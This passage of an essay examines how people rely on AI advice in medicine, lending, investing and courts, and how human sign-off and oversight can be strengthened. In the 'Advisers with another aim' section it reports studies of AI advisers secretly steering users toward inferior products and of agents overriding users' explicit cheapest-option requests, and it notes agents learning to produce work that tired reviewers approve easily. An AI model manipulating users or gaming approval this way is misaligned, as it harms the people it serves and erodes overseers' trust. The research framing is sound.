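*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a web experiment in which dermatologists rarely used an AI's correct advice to fix their own mistakes. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the dermatologist corrected the answer in only 139 of them (10%). In 569 cases the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%). In an earlier experiment, a general audience classifying works of art was more willing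 to follow an AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

The dermatologists resisted advice in general and were no better at resisting bad advice than good advice. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong and corrected a wrong answer in only 10% of the cases where it was right, so keeping their right answer in the other 86% is not evidence of good judgment. Their resistance left 1,245 mistakes uncorrected, while following wrong advice added only 82. A regulator concerned only with overreliance would have found little to object to in this group and missed most of the errors.

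### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in whether the expert could see that the advice was wrong, whether the task had a right answer, and whether it was part of her own job.

| Study | Could people see a mistake in the advice? | Was there a right answer? | Was it their own kind of work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Yes, in the image | Yes | Yes | Less deference with experience |
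| *Stuck on Suggestions*, tumour cells | Partly, in the image | Yes | Yes | Less reliance with experience |
| Dermatologists | Partly, in the image | Yes | Yes | Too little reliance |
| Mosier and colleagues, cockpit | Yes, on other instruments | Yes | Yes | Frequent errors despite experience |
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | Yes, by ear | Yes | For a minority | No benefit from experience |
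| Ma and colleagues, data-science agent | Only by tracing how the agent built the data | For the main flaw | For a minority | Most experts and novices missed the flaw |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues, farm programme | There was no mistake to see | No | The methods, but not the subject | 86% deference, no reliable benefit from experience |

Seeing an error takes more than general competence. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues gave their participants a flawed analysis to review. Most of the errors that were plain from the wording were caught by more than half of the participants. One result was a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, but the text beside it explained what a negative relationship would mean. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because that required comparing the text with the number.

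Doctors can also find it hard to judge whether an AI deserves trust in a particular case. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small Japanese study, ten physicians judged this in 20 cases each and were right 61.5% of the time, when about 50% would be expected by chance. They diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the AI correctly, and 20.8% when they had not. But easy cases may make it easier both to diagnose the patient and to judge the AI, and these physicians' diagnoses were no more accurate overall than those of ten others who had not been asked to judge the AI.

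Experts' main advantage is that wrong advice clashes with something they know, and they lose it when there is no right answer. Greater expertise may even make it easier to agree with the advice. A novice might think that only one of two ways of measuring farm productivity is correct, while an experienced analyst knows that both are respectable and has less reason to object to either. Still, the lack of a right answer can't be enough to produce deference. The university admissions officers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues had no single right answer either, and the scores hardly influenced them. However, they were looking at small differences between scores, not at arguments for one side. They were also doing their usual job, in which they had presumably formed strong views about what makes a good applicant.

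Familiar work probably helps because people form their own view before the advice arrives. The same habit could explain why radiologists and dermatologists give advice too little weight. The pilots are harder to explain, since they were doing their own job, with a right answer and the evidence in front of them. But a fire warning may be a special case, because pilots have good reason to act on it before they are sure. Shutting down a healthy engine is usually survivable on an aircraft that can fly on the other one, while ignoring a real fire may not be. That explains their response to the false alarm, but not why they missed failures when the automation gave no warning.

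No study in the table varied all three conditions, and the tools differed in accuracy and in how forcefully they gave advice. Still, the studies give a bank some reason to doubt that seniority alone will protect its customers. A veteran loan officer may recognise at once that the software has misread a florist's seasonal income. Her experience won't help her notice that a missing credit limit has lowered the score if nothing in the file shows it. On a mortgage that a sensible lender could grant or refuse, her experience may also make little difference if she reads the recommendation before making up her own mind.

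## Credit scores and ranked financial options

The experts in these studies mostly judged one thing at a time, such as a mammogram or a fire warning. A loan officer works through forty applications in an order that software chose, and an investor's app may show her ten funds out of several thousand. Ordering or narrowing the options can change what people choose, even when the software doesn't recommend any of them.

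### How a list steers a choice

A ranking determines which options a person sees. It also sets the order in which she considers them, which matters if she stops before the end. The first option becomes the default, so she will end up with it unless she finds a reason to prefer another.

Suppose a financial adviser receives a list of three funds that would suit her client equally well. She always reads about the first. In 60% of cases she goes on to the second, and in half of those she also reads about the third. She then picks one of the funds she has read about at random. She chooses the first fund every time she reads about nothing else (40% of cases), half the time when she reads about two funds (30%), and a third of the time when she reads about all three (30%):

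0.4 + 0.3 ÷ 2 + 0.3 ÷ 3 = 65%

She chooses the second fund 25% of the time and the third 10% of the time. She never overrates the first fund, but its position nearly doubles how often she chooses it.

Sales figures can't show how strong this effect is in practice, because online shops put the products that people are likely to want at the top. Ursu, in *The Power of Rankings* (2018), avoided this problem by using data from an experiment that varied the order of hotel search results. After errors were cleaned from the data, 4.5 million of the 9.9 million observations remained. A high position led people to look at a hotel but did not necessarily affect their purchases directly, according to Hospitality Net, a trade news site. The ranking worked mainly by changing which hotels they considered, as it did with the adviser's three funds.

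A loan officer has to decide on all forty applications, so a low place on the list won't stop her from opening a file unless she runs short of time or the bank runs short of money to lend. But when she opens the twelfth file, she already knows that eleven applicants scored better, and this may affect how she reads it. The hotel searches are weak evidence about that effect, because travellers can judge a hotel by their own tastes.

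### What a shortlist leaves out

Suppose software picks 5 of 300 funds for a financial adviser to consider. The five include the most suitable fund 80% of the time, and when they do, she chooses it 90% of the time. Her client gets the most suitable fund 72% of the time. Training might raise the 90%, but even if she always chose the most suitable fund when it was among the five, her client would get it only 80% of the time, because no one reviews the other 295.

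This matters more when the list consists of people. An employer receives 400 applications, and software passes 20 of them to a manager, who hires three. The company records that a person made the choice, but the manager chose only among those 20, and the software alone rejected the other 380.

The usual measures of reliance would miss those 380 people. The manager can't override a rejection she never sees, so the log contains none of her decisions about anyone outside the 20. If she often departs from the software's order within the 20, an auditor might conclude that she barely relies on it. A bank has the same gap in its records if its officers see only the applications above a minimum score. To find out how many good applicants the minimum excludes, the bank would at least need someone to read a sample of the files below it.

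The manager probably wouldn't have read all 400 applications without the software. She might have read the first 50 and stopped, which is a worse way to choose. So a shortlist can improve hiring even if most applicants don't get the human review that the company's records seem to show.

### Lenders who can depart from the score

How much lenders' reliance on a score matters depends partly on how well they would decide without it. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared an algorithm with human underwriters in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, where the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. On this evidence, a bank is wrong to let software decide the easy applications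 and send the difficult ones to its officers.

An earlier experiment found that human judgement helped with a group of borrowers. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that lend to other businesses by supplying goods and letting them pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose model scores business customers and recommends how much credit to give each one. The researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount. The slider started at the model's figure, so the recommendation remained the default.

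Lenders could depart from the model's recommendation without the slider, and many did. The average loan differed from the recommendation by 62%, although about a quarter of loans hardly differed. The slider made disagreeing easier and less awkward. Most of the interviewed lenders used the model's report to document a loan for approval, and moving the slider changed the figure on the report, so a lender who disagreed with the model could still use it as documentation. After the slider was introduced, departures from the model increased by 18% more among lenders who had it than among those who did not.

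Over the next two months, late payments also fell by 13% more in those lenders' portfolios. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, for which little data is available to a model. For public companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, extra discretion made no measurable difference. The lenders' notes suggest what information the model lacked. One customer, for example, had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start.

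Discretion did not always reduce risk. When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records than those without it. But their total orders grew much faster, so some were probably accepting more risk to win business. An override can therefore reflect a different aim as well as a different view of the borrower.

The car-loan and slider experiments seem to conflict on whether people help with difficult cases. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, suggest a way to reconcile them. They studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions drew on soft information (knowledge that is hard to put on a form, such as how an owner has dealt with past trouble), and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. A supplier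 may have traded with its customer for years, whereas a car-loan underwriter probably knows little that isn't in the file. Jansen and colleagues also found that the algorithm's advantage was larger at approval thresholds where conflicts of interest were more likely.

Loan officers can also rely on AI more than they should. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which encouraging loan officers to question AI recommendations made their decisions more accurate and fairer. Presumably, some of their earlier agreement with the AI was overreliance.

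The evidence on how much a score determines who gets a loan is still thin. The slider experiment lasted only a few months and covered business credit that was mostly interest-free. The researchers could not observe refusals directly and had to guess at them from missing transactions. Neither that experiment nor the one on car loans randomized the score itself, as the university did with its admissions scores, so they can't show how many applicants would have received a different answer with a different score. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments, may provide more evidence. It aims to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, processors and underwriters.

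### Investors and unsound suggestions

People often say they would rather take advice from a person than from an AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human) for ten topics, including finance. The average was 63, and technology was the only topic on which they preferred AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, cites research in which evidence that an AI performed well did little to reduce people's resistance to its advice.

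This aversion was not apparent when Canadians allocated money. For *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the Behavioural Insights Team and the Ontario Securities Commission asked 7,771 adults to divide an imaginary $20,000 between shares, bonds and similar fixed-income investments, and cash. A short questionnaire classed each person as a conservative, balanced or growth investor. Most then saw a suggested allocation from a human adviser, an AI tool, or a human adviser using an AI tool. Some suggestions suited the person's profile, while others clearly went against accepted investing principles, such as advising a conservative investor to put 75% into shares.

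People followed the AI about as closely as the human. They deviated least from the human with an AI tool, 8.9% less than from the human alone, but this difference was not significant at the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for multiple comparisons. Whether a suggestion was sound did not significantly affect how the three sources compared.

The experiment also shows how far unsound advice shifted people's choices. One group received no suggestion, so its average can be used in place of the first answer in the weight-of-advice formula. The table applies the formula to the percentage of money that people put into shares.

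| Investor profile | No advice | Sound suggestion | Result | Weight | Unsound suggestion | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 0.47 | 75% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 0.32 | 20% | 35% | 0.29 |
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 0.26 | 15% | 50% | 0.17 |

These weights are rough because they come from group averages and the researchers collected the data on sound suggestions about three months earlier. In every row, people gave unsound suggestions less weight than sound ones, but the unsound suggestions still influenced their choices. Conservative investors who received the unsound suggestion put an average of $9,000 into shares, compared with $7,000 for those without advice.

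The Behavioural Insights Team's headline figure is that people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. This figure exaggerates how well people could tell the two apart, because the sound suggestions were closer to what they would have chosen anyway. In the first round of the experiment, people followed the unsound suggestions more closely. Those suggestions put 20% into cash, and people tended to hold about that much cash regardless of the advice.

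Participants in the experiment could not lose money, and they had never met Alex, who appeared only on a screen. The Behavioural Insights Team expects people to follow human advisers more closely in real life, after building a relationship with them. However, some participants were already acting on AI advice outside the experiment. A third had used an AI application in the past year, and 29% of those had used it for financial information or advice. Over 90% of that smaller group said it had informed their financial decisions at least moderately.

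Newer trials let people talk to a language model instead of reading a single suggestion. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with an AI or another person, or received no advice. They judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) did find an effect on choices, among 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and gave more arguments for what they already favoured, but on average its advice moved them away from their first leanings. People's opinions of an adviser are therefore a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

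### Advisers with another aim

Advice can also be bad because it serves someone other than the recipient. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in September 2026. Each participant considered three everyday problems, either financial or emotional. The financial ones were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. For each problem, participants rated four options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

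One option was designed to best fit the scenario's needs and budget. In the financial scenarios, the others were a nonexistent product, one with expensive features the buyer didn't need, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. A neutral adviser tried to help the participant. A misaligned adviser secretly aimed to promote one of the inferior options, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to that option, 50 for another inferior option, and none for the best one. A third adviser had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

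Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the published paper, reports that the misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option about five to eight times. If 25 in 100 people would prefer an inferior option anyway, the odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 3, or about 63 in 100 people, which is about 2.5 times as many. In the financial scenarios, the shift towards inferior options was as large as 38 percentage points.

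Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% said so of the adviser with only a hidden aim, 78.9% of the one that also had manipulation tactics, and 97.5% of the neutral adviser. The tactics did not reliably make the advice more effective, and they may have made it seem more suspicious. In the 2025 version of the paper, 28.9% of people whose financial adviser had these tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim. A company that wanted to steer its customers might therefore do better with an adviser that used no special tactics.

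The participants had read descriptions of all four options before the conversation, so, like the students with the flight simulator, they had evidence against the bad advice. But the products were imaginary and had no brand names, so people had little reason to keep their first choice. They also had no money at stake. All three scenarios concerned shopping, so they are only indirect evidence about pensions or investments. The advisers ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, and they received each participant's personality profile.

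An AI agent can also steer people without being instructed to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports about 325,000 trials in which 13 agents picked flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users whose personal information they could see. Eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. This could sometimes be good service, since a wealthy traveller may prefer to pay for a shorter journey, but some agents let wealth influence their choice even when the user had explicitly asked for the cheapest option. If an agent returns only one flight, the user may never learn that a cheaper one existed.

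Hiding financial details from the agents largely removed the difference, but hiding other personal details did not, and for insurance it could increase the difference by up to 40%, because the agents inferred wealth from the remaining details. A user who hides a few sensitive facts may therefore pay more while feeling protected.

### Who bears the loss

An investor who follows bad advice loses her own money, so she bears all of *L* in the earlier formula and has a much stronger reason to check the advice than a loan officer does. She may still be unable to recognise a bad allocation. She learns slowly from experience, because a sound portfolio can lose money for years and an unsound one can do well.

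When a lender wrongly refuses credit, the applicant bears the loss, even though he didn't choose the software and may never see what it recommended. He can apply to another bank, but if that bank uses a score based on the same faulty record, he may be refused again. A financial adviser's client also bears the loss if the adviser relies too much on her software, but he can see what she bought for him and take his money elsewhere.

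The Ontario Securities Commission warns that if a few companies supply most AI investment tools, many investors may make the same trades and worsen a market shock, which would also hurt people who never used the tools. The experiments on individual investors can't measure this risk because each person's choice didn't affect prices or anyone else.

Researchers can measure an investor's potential loss fairly directly, by observing how far a suggestion moves her choice. A bank could measure the harm from wrong refusals by lending to a random sample of the people it had refused. Suppose it made €1,000 loans to 200 applicants whom its officers had refused on the software's advice, and 30 of them defaulted. The bank would lose at most €30,000. If the bank does best by approving anyone whose chance of default is below 20%, this 15% default rate would show that its officers had been refusing too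 many people, though not whether they would have refused them without the software.

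## What human sign-off adds and how it can be strengthened

If a bank finds that its officers have refused too many sound borrowers on their software's advice, it can try to improve the software. It should also ask why sign-off didn't catch the mistakes, since every officer had the right to disagree.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

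Their model has a principal and her subordinate, the agent. The agent investigates several projects and proposes one. The principal can always overrule him, and she chooses how much effort to spend investigating them herself. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she picks the one that suits her best, whatever he proposed. If she finds out nothing, she does best to accept his proposal, because some of the alternatives would lose a lot of money and she can't tell which. The agent then has real authority, although the principal has kept all of her formal authority.

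A loan officer may be allowed to reject the software's recommendation, but if she knows only what the software shows her, she is in the position of the uninformed principal. She accepts the recommendation because she has no better information, and reminding her that the decision is hers wouldn't change that.

The model also helps to estimate what her sign-off is worth. Let *B* be the profit the bank would make if every decision were right, and α the share of that profit it would make by always following the software. Let *E* be the share of cases in which the officer finds out the right decision for herself. Leaving aside the cost of her time:

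profit with sign-off = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × α × *B*

The software alone would earn α × *B*, so sign-off adds *E* × (1 − α) × *B*. Suppose perfect decisions would earn the bank €1 million a year and the software alone would earn €900,000. If the officer finds the right answer in half of all cases, her sign-off adds €50,000. If she has the same formal authority but finds the right answer in only one case in twenty, it adds €5,000, which may not cover the cost of her time.

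Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify without effort, from soft information, which she has to take on trust. A score is soft information to an officer who can't inspect it. But if the agent has hard information, even an uninformed principal can use her formal authority by refusing to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't one of the harmful ones. A loan officer could refuse to act on any score until the software showed that it had used the customer's actual credit limit rather than a substitute. She still wouldn't know whether the applicant would repay, but she would have ruled out one kind of error.

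A principal with too many responsibilities loses real authority because she has no time to inform herself. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best-run organisations still keep their managers somewhat overloaded, since subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. Software has no initiative to encourage, so this argument doesn't justify giving a loan officer forty files in a morning. It does give her manager a reason to be careful about reversing her overrides of the tool, because if he reverses most of them, she has less reason to investigate the next file.

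### Many approvals and many evaluations

In his November 2026 essay *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI agents. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) recounts his example of a manager who signs off an investment that an analyst has in effect already chosen by collecting and interpreting the figures. That analyst could now be an AI agent. Foss concedes that an AI agent is not a subordinate with incentives in the usual sense, but the comparison doesn't depend on incentives, because α also falls below 1 when software makes mistakes.

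Foss also distinguishes multiple human approvals from multiple independent evaluations. For example, if three departments all back an investment after consulting the same AI system, they may agree only because they started from the same premises.

Suppose each reviewer catches half of a tool's errors. Three reviewers who work independently miss one error in eight. But if half of the errors are obvious on the screen and the other half are invisible there, all three reviewers catch the same half, so the second and third catch no additional errors.

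*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions.

### Courts and public offices

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on human oversight consists of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Records from courts and public agencies are harder to interpret, but they come from people doing their own jobs, with someone else's liberty or safety at stake.

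Virginia judges sentencing people for nonviolent felonies received a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. These judges may not have misjudged the risk, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, which the score did not take into account.

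Overrides can also be unfair. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk level when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In other settings, the score itself may contribute to unequal treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score, and in some conditions the score widened the racial gap in their decisions.

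*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most direct test of whether overrides help. It develops a method for estimating how accurate each bail judge's overrides were, even though the outcomes for jailed defendants are missing. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

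The best evidence that ordinary employees can catch a tool's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear what the caller alleged and look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the score.

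The Associated Press reported in 2022 that staff in Allegheny County disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated calls about Black and white children. The staff reduced the gap to 9%. Their effect on accuracy was less clear.

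Elsewhere, officials rarely depart from the score. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases. They could raise the rating but not lower it, so sign-off could not correct ratings that were too high. It may also have done little to correct ratings that were too low. In 2024, The New York Times reported on a judicial review of the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that officers should have raised those ratings, because a few killings will occur even in a large group whose risk really is low.

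In 2014, Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Niklas, writing for AlgorithmWatch in 2019, attributes this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

The Spanish and Polish figures don't measure whether the few overrides improved anything. They could also understate the officials' influence, because officers and clerks entered the answers the software used. A clerk who disliked the likely result could have recorded an answer differently, and nobody would have counted that as an override.

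### Why frequent overrides prove little

It would be easy to conclude that Allegheny had good oversight and Poland had none because one office overrode its tool so much more often. But an override corrects a yes-or-no decision only if the recommendation was wrong. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, an officer's overrides reduce the number of errors only when:

share of wrong recommendations rejected ÷ share of right recommendations rejected > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

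With a tool that is right 90% of the time, this ratio has to exceed 9. Officer A in the earlier comparison rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 1% of the right ones, a ratio of 45, so her overrides helped. An officer who overrides at random has a ratio of 1 and makes things worse with any tool that is right more than half the time. If the tool is right 98% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 49. An officer with a good eye for mistakes may not reach that, and the better the tool becomes, the fewer people can usefully correct it. (If wrongly refusing someone does more harm than wrongly approving someone, or the reverse, the count has to give those errors more weight.)

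People can also override a tool out of habit. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant, so most of these overrides may have been right. But a clinician who routinely dismisses alerts without reading them provides no more oversight than a clerk who accepts every profile.

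Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, thinks people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so override the AI more often in the cases where it would help them most. Himmelreich proposes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI. That makes sense for the 90% of bail judges whose overrides did worse than the algorithm. But it would also have stopped the other 10% from overriding, and it would have made the hotline staff in Allegheny follow scores that were wrong because of a technical fault. A commitment to defer therefore needs an exception for signs that the tool has broken, and someone must still be able to notice those signs.

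### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. These policies depend on people being able to recognise and correct a tool's mistakes, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies can then do harm by letting an agency present a faulty or controversial tool as safe on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. When the tool fails, the front-line worker who signed off is blamed instead of the officials who chose the tool and the company that built it.

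Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. A democratic body would then review the plan.

The Allegheny staff show that people can correct a tool. This is the kind of evidence Green's proposal asks for, so it doesn't refute the proposal. A harder problem for Green is whether oversight rules make agencies adopt tools they would otherwise reject. The 41 policies show that governments rely on oversight, but not what they would have done without it. Some would probably have bought the same software and used it with no human review.

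In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that research and regulation have focused too much on the relationship between an AI system and the person assigned to watch it. She thinks the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. A loan officer can object more easily if her manager takes objections seriously and the team that maintains the software answers her questions. This suggests that human review could work better in a well-run office than it has with isolated reviewers. Banks's argument also supports Green on an important point, since a rule that merely requires a named reviewer leaves most of those relationships unchanged.

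People may want a human decision-maker for reasons besides accuracy. An applicant can show an officer the statement that proves his credit limit, and he may have nobody to show it to if the software decides alone. But the bank could give him that chance by handling complaints well, without having an officer sign off on all 5,000 applications.

### What overseers need

Green's argument is strongest where an organisation does nothing to help its reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, set out what reviewers need. Reviewers have to understand what the system is doing, stay alert enough to notice when something is wrong, and keep up the skills of the underlying job. They also have to want to check well and work somewhere that rewards it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using AI erodes several of these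 capacities.

They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the agents can become better at producing work that is easy to approve. A bank could create a similar loop by retraining its loan software on past decisions, because every "refuse" that an officer accepted without reading the file would count as evidence that the software had been right.

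Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for AI agents but do not test them. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on simpler advisory tools, with mixed results.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Aghion and Tirole remark that members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A loan officer who starts from a recommendation may be in the same position. One remedy is to make her decide before she sees the recommendation. This is a type of "cognitive forcing", a family of designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. The idea came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples from these fields, including checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the rule that a doctor should consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

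Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a bank that let its officers choose their own software would probably not get the safest design.

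Later results in medicine are less encouraging. In the trial with the failing heart-sound AI, physicians who answered first did no better overall, and they did worse once the AI was always wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

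Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably helps only if people have good reason to stick with their first decision. Many participants in the heart-sound trial had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. An experienced loan officer with a full file has a stronger basis for her decision, but nobody has shown that deciding first helps her.

Even so, having officers decide first on the 250 files a year suggested earlier would be a worthwhile way to measure their reliance, and it would take little time. If they did this for all 5,000 files, the bank would lose most of the time it bought the software to save.

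### Planting errors

Another remedy is to plant known errors in a tool's output and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries. A bank could invent 100 applications, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into an officer's 5,000 files, without affecting any real applicant. If she rejected 60 of these recommendations, the bank could estimate that she catches about 60% of errors of that kind, give or take 10 percentage points. The bank would also need invented files with correct recommendations, to see how many of those she rejected.

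Planted errors can also make real ones easier to notice, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports have long inserted images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to keep screeners attentive.

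Planted errors give officers enough incentive to check only if they are frequent or the penalty for missing one is large. The officer who bears a tenth of the loss from an error gains €5 from a check that costs her €30. If 2% of her files contained planted errors and a check revealed half of them, the penalty for missing one would have to be €2,500 to make checking worthwhile. A fine that large would be absurd, so planted errors are better suited to measuring attention than to increasing it.

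Officers may also learn to recognise the invented files, especially if the files are too similar. And testing whether officers catch typing errors doesn't show whether they would catch mistakes about gig workers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers can misuse the data to judge performance, and that people start working to score well on a measure once it becomes a target.

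### Time, training and accountability

An officer with four hours to review forty files has six minutes for each. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, she can check only twelve. The bank can give her fewer files, or it can choose which twelve she should check, such as refusals close to the cut-off and applicants from groups that were rare in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, enforcing breaks and rotating people between tasks. There is little direct evidence on how much any of these measures would improve loan decisions. But nobody can read a file in fifteen seconds, so measuring the time between opening and signing is a simple way to find sign-offs that can't have been checks.

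The evidence for training is better. In the experiment with two-person crews, teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That is plausible, because seeing a recommendation prompts a trained person to check it, but she gets no prompt when a warning is missing. Experiencing failures may work better than being told about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), participants who experienced failures of a decision aid during training then checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though not always thoroughly enough. The experiment had only 24 participants.

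Reviewers also need to keep practising the work they review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and writing none, would stop noticing a strategic omission. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI assistance. Loan officers could also get this practice from the files they decide before seeing the score.

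The evidence on accountability is mixed. Accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots described earlier. But in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. It therefore seems to matter what a bank holds its officers accountable for. If officers have to explain every override and nothing else, they are accountable for disagreeing with the tool rather than for making accurate decisions.

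The legal scholar Thomas Smith argues that following reliably better advice is often rational, but that institutions may erode the abilities on which human control depends if they demand reasons only from people who depart from that advice (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). He doubts that telling people to be bolder would help, because this erosion can happen without any single decision to follow the advice being a mistake or a failure of courage.

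A bank could correct this imbalance by asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements as well as overrides. The reasons should refer to something in the file that the software did not supply. Otherwise officers may repeat the software's arguments, as most participants did in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues.

### Showing rival options

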